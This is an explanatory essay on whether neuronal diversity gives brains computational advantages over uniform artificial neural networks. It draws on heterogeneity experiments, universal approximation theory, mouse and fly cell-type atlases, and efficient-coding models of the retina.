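# Does neuronal diversity give brains computational advantages that uniform artificial networks lack?

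## What does it mean for a network's neurons to be diverse or alike?

Neuronal diversity is the variation among a brain's nerve cells in shape, chemistry, wiring and electrical behaviour. Biologists distinguish thousands of kinds of neuron in mammalian brains. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, descend from a 1943 model of the nerve cell. Almost all of them consist of many copies of a few simple units. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have not settled whether brains gain anything from this difference.

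In *Towards NeuroAI*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) describe neuronal diversity as an enabling factor for intelligent behaviour. They propose new kinds of unit to remedy several weaknesses of artificial networks, including heavy use of data and power, fragility under small changes to the input, and the loss of old skills while learning new ones. Their case rests largely on an analogy with brains, which have diverse neurons and do better in these respects. But brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways, including how they learn and what evolution built into them, so the analogy is not enough to establish that diversity is the cause. That requires experiments, and experimenters have used "diversity" to mean different things.

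### The neuron and the point neuron

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at synapses, most of which are on its dendrites, the branches that spread from the cell body. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the cell's voltage. In the textbook scheme, which the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes and then questions, these changes travel passively towards the cell body and add up wherever they meet. When the total crosses a threshold near the start of the axon, the cell's output fibre, the neuron produces a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that triggers signals to other cells. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described this scheme mathematically in 1943 and showed that networks of such threshold devices can carry out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT.

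The standard artificial unit, the point neuron, is a modest generalisation of theirs:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The bias b shifts the point where the unit starts to respond. The activation function f is a fixed nonlinear function, very often f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs (1, 2), weights (0.5, −1) and a bias of 2, w·x + b is 0.5, so the output is also 0.5. Lowering the bias to 1 makes w·x + b equal −0.5, so the output becomes 0.

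A point neuron is so called because its equation ignores the cell's extent in space. In a real pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, a synapse's effect depends on its position. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) explains that synapses close to the cell body have a roughly linear effect, while the far more numerous synapses on distant branches act in local groups. If a group receives enough input at once, its branch generates its own spike, which can hold the cell nearer to its firing threshold for as long as half a second. The equation also ignores time. A point neuron's output depends only on its current inputs, whereas a real neuron's response to an input fades gradually. The neuron's time constant is how long that response takes to decay to about 37% of its initial value.

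Training sets the weights. The designer chooses a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ

where η is a small step size. For a single unit with target output t and loss L = ½(y − t)², the derivative is (y − t) · f′(w·x + b) · xᵢ, so a weight changes in proportion to the error and to the input it carried. In a network of many layers, the backpropagation algorithm obtains the same derivatives by the chain rule. The bias changes in the same way. The function f does not change, nor does anything else that the designer built into the unit.

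Units that start out alike may end up doing different jobs. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, because no straight line separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) show in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* how three units can compute it together. One computes OR, another computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), and the third computes the AND of their outputs. All three apply the same step function, which gives 1 when its argument is at least 0. Weights of (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5 make a unit an OR gate, and weights of (−1, −1) and a bias of 1.5 make it a NAND gate.

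Training produces divisions of labour like this by itself, as long as something breaks the initial symmetry between units. If two units in a layer started with identical biases and identical incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent would always update them identically, which is why engineers start from random weights. So finding specialised units in a trained network is not evidence that the network needed different kinds of unit to begin with. The dispute is about heterogeneity, meaning differences in units' built-in properties rather than in their learned weights. In a homogeneous network, all units follow the same equation with the same built-in parameters.

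### Four things called diversity

The simplest way to make a network heterogeneous is to use the same equation for every unit but vary a number in it. Golmohammadi, Luboeinski and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity*, varied the time constants. Their standard network had 250 units with feedback connections. They held the connections, weights, input and noise fixed and drew the time constants at random from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, 0.1, 1 or 10. Every unit runs at the same speed when the variance is zero, while a variance of 10 gives a mix that includes very fast and very slow units. *Dive into the Power of Neuronal Heterogeneity* (2023) similarly leaves the connections unmodified, to separate any effect of the varied neurons from the effect of learned weights.

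A cell type is a group of neurons that share gene expression and, often, shape, wiring and electrical behaviour. Types therefore differ in several properties at once, including rules about which other cells they connect to, rather than in a single value on such a scale. Neurons within a type also vary. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment by Krishnan Padmanabhan and Nathaniel Urban on mitral cells, a single type in the mouse's olfactory bulb, in which varied populations carried about twice as much information as uniform ones.

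The crudest wiring rule of this sort is Dale's law, which in its classical form requires a neuron's outgoing synapses either all to excite their targets or all to inhibit them. Even the "homogeneous" version of Golmohammadi and colleagues' standard network had four excitatory units for each inhibitory one, so a network can be uniform in one respect and divided into types in another. When they relaxed the rule and let units send mixed signals, performance barely changed, while the spread of time constants still mattered. But two populations that differ only in the sign of their output don't represent the types found in a brain well, so the result is weak evidence about richer wiring rules.

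Other researchers use "diversity" for units that are individually more complicated, usually because they have active dendrites, branches that respond nonlinearly to their own inputs before those inputs reach the cell body. In the version that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, studied, a unit with K branches computes

h = f(w₁·x + b₁) + f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + f(w_K·x + b_K)

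Each branch is in effect a point neuron, but the branches share a single output.

Diversity may also occur over time, when one unit behaves differently on different occasions. In brains, this happens through neuromodulation, in which signals such as dopamine change how neurons respond or learn, beyond directly exciting or inhibiting them. Engineers often imitate part of this with gating, which switches units on and off or scales them according to context. Iyer and colleagues built units that combine gating with dendrites. Each unit multiplies the ordinary weighted sum of its inputs by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how strongly its dendritic segments respond to a separate context signal. The same input can therefore produce a large output in one context and almost none in another.

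The most confusing of these usages is "diversity" to mean complexity. The units Wu and colleagues use are more complex than point neurons, but all the units in a given network have the same number of branches and obey the same equation, so the network is just as homogeneous as one made of point neurons. *NeuronSeek* (Pei, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists "neuronal diversity" among its keywords, but its method searches for one formula to suit a given dataset and then builds a network out of units that use it. The formula varies only between tasks. If such a network does well, that shows the value of a better unit, but not of a mixture of units. To show that a mixture helps, an experimenter would have to show that it outperforms a network made entirely of the best single unit in it.

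A neuron with this sort of complexity can even behave like a small network of simple, uniform units. *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning* cites a detailed simulation of a hippocampal pyramidal cell. A two-layer network of point neurons easily reproduced the simulated cell's input-output behaviour, measured in firing rates.

### What universal approximation settles

There is a well-known mathematical reason to doubt that diversity could matter at all. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that sums of a single fixed function, applied to differently weighted inputs, can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded domain. More exactly, take any continuous g on the unit cube [0,1]ᵈ and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there are a number of units m, weights w₁, …, w_m, biases b₁, …, b_m and output coefficients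 a₁, …, a_m such that

|a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m f(w_m·x + b_m) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for every x in the cube. Cybenko's proof covered continuous S-shaped functions f. Mukherjee and Talukdar give the exact condition, which Moshe Leshno and colleagues published in 1993: a continuous f will do if and only if it is not a polynomial. (Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree k never has a degree above k, however many units contribute.)

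A network with one kind of unit can already approximate every continuous function, so mixing in other kinds cannot add to the functions it can approximate. Something similar holds for tasks that unfold in time. Golmohammadi and colleagues note that random networks with feedback are universal approximators as their size goes to infinity, whatever their level of heterogeneity. Diversity therefore offers no advantage in principle for functions of this kind.

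But the theorem establishes only that such a network exists and gives no bound on its number of units, m. For one input, if the slope of g never exceeds C, a staircase of threshold units can approximate it, with each unit switching on at its own point and adding just enough to bring the total up to g. If the m switching points are evenly spaced, g changes by at most C/m between them, so about C/ε units are enough to keep the error within ε. With a maximum slope of 1 and an error of 0.01, that is 100 units. A comparable construction for d inputs divides the cube into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units, or ten billion for ten inputs and δ = 0.1.

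Changing a network's design can greatly reduce the number of units it needs, as the case of depth shows. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction by Matus Telgarsky that starts from a tent-shaped function with one peak, which a tiny network can compute exactly. Feeding the output of one such network into another doubles the number of peaks, and so does every further copy. A deep network therefore produces exponentially many peaks with a fixed number of units per layer, while a sufficiently shallow one needs exponentially many units to match it. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), proved that the gap can be exponential even between networks whose depth differs by a single layer. Deep and shallow networks are both universal despite this gap, so universality does not rule out a comparable reduction from diverse neurons, though nothing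 guarantees one.

In Golmohammadi and colleagues' finite networks, 50 units with widely spread time constants outperformed a uniform network ten times larger on easy, medium and hard tasks. But they trained only a final linear readout and left all the internal weights at their random values, so the uniform units could not become different through learning. That is about the most favourable setting for built-in variety, and the size advantage may well shrink when every weight is trained.

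Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates what a network can represent from what training finds and from how well the result holds up on new data. Universal approximation concerns only representation. Two networks that can both represent a solution may differ not only in size but also in how many examples they need to learn it, how reliably they train, and how much energy they use. Wu and colleagues cite figures showing that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times as much, so two designs that do the same arithmetic can use very different amounts of energy.

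### Three claimed benefits and a fair test

Researchers most often claim that diversity improves learning and reliability. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Robustness is how well performance holds up under noise, damage, unfamiliar inputs or badly chosen training settings. Continual learning means learning tasks one after another without losing earlier ones or the ability to learn new ones. Its typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task rapidly loses an earlier one. This happens because gradient descent lowers the loss on the current data, and nothing in the update rule above stops it from changing weights that the earlier task relied on.

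A claim that diversity brings any of these benefits depends on a fair comparison between a diverse network and a uniform one. Designers should give both networks the same number of parameters, the same amount of computation and equal information, and should spend equal effort tuning each.

Wu and colleagues show why parameter counts matter when comparing networks. A layer of 8 point neurons with 8 inputs has 64 weights. Giving each neuron four dendritic branches raises the total to 256, so any improvement might come from the extra weights alone. They therefore cut the number of neurons in each layer by a factor of √K, where K is the number of branches. Here that leaves 4 neurons, each with 4 branches of 4 inputs, for a total of 64 weights. In image-recognition networks matched this way, dendritic units learned about as well as point neurons, as long as the network kept at least a quarter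 of the original number of neurons. The dendritic networks also needed less communication, because fewer outputs had to travel between layers. When units evolve over time, computation needs a separate check, because a network that runs for a thousand time steps uses each weight a thousand times.

Tuning is harder to equalise between uniform and varied networks, and easier to overlook. Golmohammadi and colleagues report that uniform networks also do well with a suitable time constant. On a simulated decision-making task, uniform networks with short time constants beat the varied ones, some of whose units were too slow for it. The researchers reply that finding the right value takes an extensive search, which a broad spread of values avoids. This is a fair point, but the benefit is then less searching, a form of robustness to badly chosen settings, rather than a higher limit on performance.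 Somebody also still has to choose the shape of the spread, because performance in their tests rose steadily with variance for long-tailed distributions but not for uniform or normal ones.

Extra information most easily enters a comparison in studies of forgetting. The network of Iyer and colleagues receives a context signal as an additional input, so a plain network without that signal has less information about which task it is performing. Iyer and colleagues point out that an earlier method, context-dependent gating, needs the exact identity of the task during both training and testing. A network that always receives the task's identity can keep a separate set of units for each task, which makes forgetting much easier to prevent, whatever kind of units it has. Such a system should therefore be compared with a uniform network that receives the same context signal or task label.

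## How many kinds of neuron do brains have, and what are they for?

The case for putting varied units into artificial networks starts from the variety of neurons in brains. Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew that variety more than a century ago, and later anatomists sorted neurons by shape, connections, electrical behaviour and a few marker proteins. They had most success in the retina, where they found dozens of types, many with one identifiable job, such as responding to upward motion. Richard Masland, who worked on the retina, estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Neuroscientists expected the cortex, as the seat of higher cognition, to be at least as diverse as the retina, but when gene sequencing allowed them to survey whole brains, they found most of the diversity outside the cortex (Chen and Macosko, 2026, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*).

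### How researchers make a cell atlas

Nearly all the cells in an animal carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them, which it copies into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures those copies in individual cells. Researchers break a piece of brain into separate cells, or extract just the nuclei, and trap each one in a droplet, where a molecular barcode attaches to its RNA. After sequencing, researchers use the barcodes to tell which molecules came from which cell. The result is a table of RNA counts, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

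A clustering algorithm then groups cells with similar rows. A common method links every cell to the cells it most resembles and searches for sets of cells with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Researchers can run the algorithm again inside each group until the resulting groups differ in too few genes to be worth separating. Breaking up the tissue destroys the record of where each cell sat, so researchers use a separate technique to recover it. Fluorescent probes stick to the RNA of selected genes in thin slices of brain, a microscope records the pattern in each cell, and a program assigns the cell to the cluster it matches best.

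Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used both methods to map the whole brain of the adult mouse. They sequenced about 7 million cells, or about 5% of the number in one brain, and kept about 4 million after removing damaged cells, debris and droplets containing two cells. From about 8,460 genes that distinguished clusters of cells from one another, they chose 500 to probe in 59 brain slices, where they located a further 4.3 million cells. The atlas has four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Of the clusters, 117 consist of glia, blood-vessel cells and other non-neuronal cells, leaving 5,205 types of neuron at the finest level.

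### Counts from other atlases and other animals

A second team, which included Chen and Macosko, published a mouse brain atlas in the same year, sorting 4.4 million sequenced nuclei into 5,030 clusters. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compares the two atlases and finds that they have similar regional patterns as well as similar totals. The number of clusters per region had a rank correlation of 0.91 between the atlases, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. The correlation for the number of cells sampled per region was only 0.71, so differences in sampling are unlikely to explain the regional pattern. Clusters in Yao and colleagues' atlas ranged from 9 to 264,669 cells. Most types were rare, while each atlas's ten largest clusters held 29% of the cells in Yao and colleagues' atlas and 52% in the other.

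Yet a table in *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the entire mouse brain with only 308 clusters, 262 of them neuronal. The seventeenfold difference between the two atlases probably comes from their methods rather than from the mice.

Comparisons between species are even harder. Quanta Magazine's *Fed on Reams of Cell Data, AI Maps New Neighborhoods* describes the first draft of a human atlas, which defines 3,313 types from 3 million cells taken from the brains of three people who had died. That is fewer types than in the mouse, but a human brain has around 170 billion cells, so the researchers examined roughly one in 57,000 and could easily have missed rare types. They also grouped the cells more coarsely, into 461 clusters.

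Using a connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring, researchers distinguish about 8,000 kinds of neuron in the fruit fly by shape and connections. University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons* reports a proposal to group these into about 200 basic plans, with one set of genes laying down each plan and another producing small variations in shape and wiring within it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that biologists have named every one. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *First complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system* gives 302 for the hermaphrodite and 385 for the male. In 1986 John White and colleagues sorted the hermaphrodite's neurons into 118 classes, an average of fewer than three neurons per class.

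By these counts, a fly has more kinds of neuron than a mouse or a human. The ranking means little because the criteria differ, but the counts don't support the idea that cleverer animals owe their abilities to having more types.

### Where one type ends and the next begins

The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide them. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, published in 2025, groups the same set of about 433,000 cells into 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 clusters, depending on the level of detail. The number of regions in a brain map also depends on the level of detail. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 algorithm, CellTransformer, that divides the mouse brain into neighbourhoods according to which cells are next to one another. Users can choose how fine a map it produces, from 25 neighbourhoods to 1,300.

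The choice of level does no harm if the types are discrete, with clear gaps between them. Suppose a gene is sixteen times as active in one population of cells as in another, and its activity varies little within each. A rule that separates groups only when their typical activity differs at least twofold will yield two types, and so will a rule that requires only a 1.4-fold difference. If instead the activity rises smoothly by a factor of sixteen from the front of a region to the back, the twofold rule can divide the gradient into four "types" and the 1.4-fold rule into eight, although the tissue has no boundaries between them.

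Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's neuronal diversity consists of distinct types and how much is gradual variation, and the mouse atlas contains evidence for both. Yao and colleagues tested their groups by withholding a fifth of the cells at a time and training a classifier on the rest. The classifier assigned the withheld cells to the correct subclass with a median accuracy of 98%, but its median accuracy for the finer clusters was 87%. The team also found gradual front-to-back transitions in the hypothalamus. The 500 genes they measured in brain slices could not distinguish a few hundred pairs of closely related clusters.

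Even high accuracy in such a test does not prove that a boundary is natural. If people were sorted into ten-year age bands, their dates of birth would predict their bands perfectly, even though there is no important difference between being 39 and being 40. Still, the broad divisions seem secure. Most neuronal clusters release either glutamate, which usually excites other neurons, or GABA, which usually inhibits them, and only 62 clusters have the machinery to release both. The doubtful boundaries are mostly between the finest clusters, which bring the count into the thousands.

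The dispute over whether neurons vary continuously or fall into discrete types affects what an engineer would copy. Continuous variation in a brain region resembles the spread of time constants in Golmohammadi and colleagues' networks, while discrete types would be closer to a network built from several designs of unit.

### Where the diversity lies

Yao and colleagues sorted nearly all the neurons in their atlas into six broad groups by gene expression and location:

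| Group of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
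| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

Some clusters appear in two rows because neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble those in neighbouring parts of the forebrain. The excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas account for only about a tenth of neuronal clusters.

Yao and colleagues describe this pattern as a split between the dorsal (upper) and ventral (lower) parts of the brain. The dorsal part has relatively few neuronal types that differ greatly from one another, while the ventral part has many more types that are closely related. Chen and Macosko instead describe the small subdivisions of the hypothalamus and brainstem as mostly consisting of "highly discrete, bespoke cell types", whereas the subdivisions of the cortex repeat largely the same types with modest local changes.

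These descriptions suggest different conclusions, because a stricter rule would merge closely related clusters first. If the ventral types were numerous only because they had been divided finely, their lead should disappear at a coarser level. The table allows a rough check. The midbrain and hindbrain group in the fifth row has 2.8 times as many clusters as the excitatory group in the first row, and 2.2 times as many subclasses. The lead is smaller for subclasses but still there, so it does not depend entirely on how finely the cells were divided.

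### Growing by copying and growing by adding types

Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by dividing the brain into two subsystems. In their account, the learning subsystem (cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum) learns within an animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem (hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum) runs largely innate programs that maintain the body and supply drives and rewards.

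They express the difference as a scaling law, a formula for how one quantity grows with another. If a region has N neurons and T types, a power law has the form

T = c · N^α

where c is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly types accumulate. With α = 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons has 10 times as many types. With α = 1.5 it has 1,000 times as many. Those two values are only illustrations. Chen and Macosko plot types against neurons for regions of the mouse brain, and describe the growth as sublinear (α below 1) in the learning subsystem and superlinear (α above 1) in the steering subsystem, but their text gives no fitted exponents.

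They argue that in the learning subsystem, evolution adds capacity by making more copies of the same circuit. The function of a patch of cortex depends mainly on its inputs and what it has learned, so the same few cell types can serve for vision, language or mathematics. This would also explain how the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years, since the expansion required no new designs, only genetic instructions for precursor cells to keep dividing for longer.

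The steering subsystem has no such repeated circuit. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing. The brainstem must activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. A circuit for swallowing would not help much with vomiting or shivering, so each new behaviour needs new components. They compare these circuits to a company's software for tax codes and compliance checks, where programmers have to write out every special case.

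The explanation fits the copying half of the law better than the other half. Combining two equal regions doubles the number of neurons. If the regions share no types, the number of types also doubles, which gives α = 1. If they share all their types, the number of types stays the same and α is 0. Adding bespoke circuits therefore accounts for an exponent of about 1. An exponent above 1 also requires larger regions to have fewer neurons per type, and that trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a region cannot have more types than neurons. The plot compares regions of one species at one time, so showing that they *evolved* this way requires comparisons between species. Chen and Macosko offer some, noting for example that the cortex, the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body (a learning centre) have kept similar numbers of types over evolutionary time.

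The division into two subsystems comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, signals that determine what different areas learn. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes how Byrnes developed similar ideas into a theory of the whole brain. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses, such as the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects motion, faces and threats. It can trigger a flinch when a small dark thing skitters towards the body, but it has no concept of a spider. The learning subsystem acquires that concept, and Byrnes proposes that some of its circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.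 Once such a circuit has linked the concept to the flinch, the word "spider" alone can set off the innate response.

Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", and cites the uneven distribution of cell types as evidence for it. Chen and Macosko, who helped to discover that distribution, use the theory to explain it. In their preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, they thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and Marblestone for helpful conversations. Marblestone's essay and the preprint rest on the same observation, so they should not count as independent confirmations of the theory.

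Better evidence for the steering half comes from experiments that stimulate particular groups of cells. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies in which such stimulation produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. These studies link specific cell types to specific drives, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the thousands of types in the atlases.

### Why an instinct might need its own cell types

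In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview from December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why a drive should require a special kind of cell. Marblestone replies that an innate circuit has to connect the right neurons without any learning, so the genome needs some way to specify which neuron should connect to which. He thinks that, most likely, cells carry different receptors and other proteins, and two cells form a synapse on contact if their proteins match.

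The computational neuroscientist Patrick Mineault took up Patel's question in the 2026 essay *Cell types: encoding the brain's BIOS*. Mineault had long regarded cell types as an "implementation detail" but came to see them as a useful way to think about innate behaviour. The essay draws on an argument by Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, that an animal's primary rewards come from inside its own nervous system. A steak, for example, is rewarding because circuits in the brain assign value to its fat, salt and warmth. The genome has to encode those circuits, since an animal cannot learn what to value without some values to start from.

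Cell types can reduce the information a genome needs to specify a brain's wiring. A circuit of 10,000 neurons has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible connections, counting each direction separately, so a genome that listed them all would need 100 million yes-or-no entries. If the neurons fall into 100 types, and whether one neuron connects to another depends only on their types, then 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries are enough, one for each pairing of sender type and receiver type. The genome must also ensure that each neuron ends up with the right type, but the sequence of cell divisions and chemical signals that builds the embryo can do this without a list of individual cells.

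Some compression of this kind is unavoidable for a whole brain, because a genome is too small to list every connection. A brain of 100 million neurons has 10¹⁶ possible connections, while a genome of 3 billion letters holds about 6 billion bits, much of it irrelevant to the brain. Real brains are sparsely connected, but even a list of only the existing connections would be more than 400 times too long for the genome, at 1,000 connections per neuron and about 27 bits to identify each target.

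Rules that wire neurons by type cannot distinguish between two neurons of the same type. They are adequate for a reflex, where all the cells in a group do the same job, but useless for storing a memory of a particular face, which depends on differences between individual connections. The calculation therefore predicts many types where circuits are innate and few where learning sets the connections, which broadly matches the atlases. The worm also fits this prediction, with a largely fixed wiring plan and fewer than three neurons per class.

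The argument shows that the rules need molecular labels, but these do not strictly have to mark discrete types. Seven surface proteins, each either present or absent, can label 2⁷ = 128 kinds of cell, but a gradient of a single protein can also control how far a growing fibre extends along a region. Marblestone allows for such alternatives in the interview, saying that evolution needs either special cell types or some other kind of wiring rule.

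A label that guides wiring need not affect what a neuron computes. Two neurons could carry different surface proteins, connect to different partners, and still apply the same function to their inputs. Artificial networks do not need such labels, because engineers write the connections into the program. So if most of the brain's neuron types exist to guide wiring, their number is no reason to expect a uniform network to compute less well.

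### How well the account holds up

The brain's learning regions, such as the cortex, contain several types of neuron. Yao and colleagues divide the inhibitory neurons of the cortex into two classes, which come from different parts of the embryonic brain and each contain further types. Most of the excitatory neurons also fall into two very distinct classes, with different subclasses in different layers. The same types recur across the cortex, so they add little to the brain's total number of types, but a small number of types can still be essential. Going from one kind of unit to ten may matter far more than going from ten to a thousand. Marblestone thinks the cortex has enough types "to build a learning algorithm", which implies that the algorithm needs more than one. Counting cell types cannot settle how many it needs, and models in which types emerge from optimisation address that question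 more directly.

The two subsystems also don't map exactly onto the anatomy. Byrnes and Marblestone both assign the amygdala to the learning side, yet Yao and colleagues found that neurons in the amygdala's striatum-like parts closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, and grouped the two together. Marblestone also notes that about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the fly's mushroom body, a learning centre. Its dependence on diverse teaching signals agrees with the steering account, but also means that diversity outside a learning circuit can shape what happens inside it.

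A larger difficulty is that neurons with different gene expression may compute in the same way. To see which genes distinguish types, Yao and colleagues repeated their classification test with restricted sets of genes. Genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off, identified a cell's subclass with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was 90% for genes with a direct role in signalling, such as those for ion channels and receptors, and 88% for genes for the adhesion proteins that help cells recognise one another. So subclasses do differ in molecules that affect electrical behaviour and wiring. But 534 marker genes picked at random reached 75%, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. A high score for one set of genes therefore does not show that those genes make a type useful.

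Direct measurements of electrical behaviour would be more convincing. In *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) combine gene expression, shape and electrical properties in one map of the mouse brain, which they note existing atlases lacked. Such a map can show where genetic differences accompany differences in how cells respond, but it doesn't establish what a neuron does in a working circuit. As The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* explains, neuroscientists used to define a neuron's function by the one thing it responded to, such as the animal's location or speed. Recordings over the past decade have shown that many neurons respond to several variables and that their responses change with context. A neuron's genetic type can constrain these responses without determining them.

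Much of the diversity may also have no function and be a by-product of how brains develop. *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*, a 2025 study of the fruit fly, pooled new and published data into an atlas of 329,466 neurons from the central brain, enough to sample each neuron there almost ten times. Its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Adult Neurons Retain a Molecular Record of Their Birth*, reports that a neuron's genetic identity "overwhelmingly reflects its developmental origin", meaning which precursor cell it came from and when it was born. Mouse neurons also show traces of their origins. For instance, some neurons deep in the cerebellum are genetically closer to those of the medulla, in the lower brainstem, than to those of the cerebellum's cortex.

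On this view, two clusters may differ simply because their ancestors did, without the difference serving any function. The hypothalamus and brainstem might then have more types because they develop from more varied precursors. Chen and Macosko observe that even the midbrain, an ancient and highly conserved region, has continued to gain new types, and they think this shows a continuing evolutionary advantage. But new types could also accumulate by chance if small changes in gene expression did no harm.

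Differences between neuron types can reflect both origin and function. If the genome has to wire innate circuits by molecular label, a cell's ancestry is a convenient source of labels, because cell division produces the labels in an orderly way. The fly's ground plans may be an example, since some genes coordinate a neuron's overall plan while others adjust its shape and connections. NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* describes atlases that could show which differences are present while neurons are still forming connections. A difference that appears only after the wiring is complete cannot have guided it. To learn whether a difference matters, experimenters would have to remove it, for example by making one type express the genes of a neighbouring type, and see whether the circuit or the animal's behaviour changes.

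## When does a network gain from having more than one kind of unit?

Modellers test whether a circuit needs several types of unit by optimising a network for a task under a constraint, such as a limit on the number of spikes. If units that start out alike end up in separate groups, some division of labour probably helps with the task. But the groups may differ only in their weights, as in the XOR example.

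### Saving spikes in the retina

The oldest models of this sort concern the senses. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory neurons evolved to carry as much information as possible about natural stimuli with a limited number of spikes, because spikes use energy. *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise* describes Simon Laughlin's early solution, in which a single neuron uses all its response levels equally often. Laughlin found an interneuron in the blowfly's eye that does this.

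With several neurons, it also matters which direction of change each one responds to. Many sensory systems contain ON cells, which fire when a stimulus increases, and OFF cells, which fire when it decreases. *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways* notes that the two pathways separate at the first synapse in the vertebrate retina, and that flies have a similar split.

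Splitting neurons into ON and OFF cells can save spikes. Suppose brightness is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and each of two noiseless neurons either fires one spike or stays silent. If both are ON cells with different thresholds, low brightness produces no spikes, medium produces one and high produces two, an average of one spike. If one is instead an OFF cell that fires only at low brightness, and the ON cell fires only at high, the three levels still produce three different responses, so the pair carries the same information (log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits). But medium brightness now produces no spikes, and the average falls to two-thirds of a spike. With ten cells and eleven equally likely levels, an even split lowers the average from 5 spikes to about 2.7.

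Julijana Gjorgjieva, Haim Sompolinsky and Markus Meister found the same pattern in a fuller model in *Benefits of Pathway Splitting in Sensory Coding* (2014). When each neuron's firing rate was capped, the best ON–OFF pair transmitted exactly as much information as the best ON–ON pair but used fewer spikes on average. The difference can be far larger if the important stimuli are rare and extreme. In the example above, if low and high brightness each occur only 0.5% of the time, the ON–OFF pair fires 0.01 spikes on average. The two ON cells still fire one spike on average, because one of them responds to medium brightness, which occurs the rest of the time.

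The best way to divide a larger population into ON and OFF cells depends on how the quality of the code is measured. In *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019) compared two measures, the information in the responses and the error of the best linear decoder, and found that they predicted different mixes. The best mix also depends on assumptions about noise, which explain some apparent disagreements between studies. Signal strength also affects how much a second pathway contributes. In *Adaptive feature detection from differential processing in parallel retinal pathways*, retinal cells that combine ON and OFF inputs relied mostly on one pathway when signals were weak and on both when they were strong.

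In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding of natural movies* (2018), Samuel Ocko, Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied efficient coding to moving scenes. They gave a model retina two populations of cells and a fixed limit on total firing, then optimised the cells' spacing and their sensitivity to detail and change. The populations came to resemble midget and parasol cells, the two main types in the primate retina. Midget cells are numerous and resolve fine detail, while parasol cells are sparser and respond to faster changes. When the researchers added a nonlinearity that prevented negative firing rates, each type split into ON and OFF cells. These four types make up about 70% of the cells that carry signals out of the primate retina. But the linear model had two populations from the start, so it is a better explanation of how two types should differ than of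 why there should be two.

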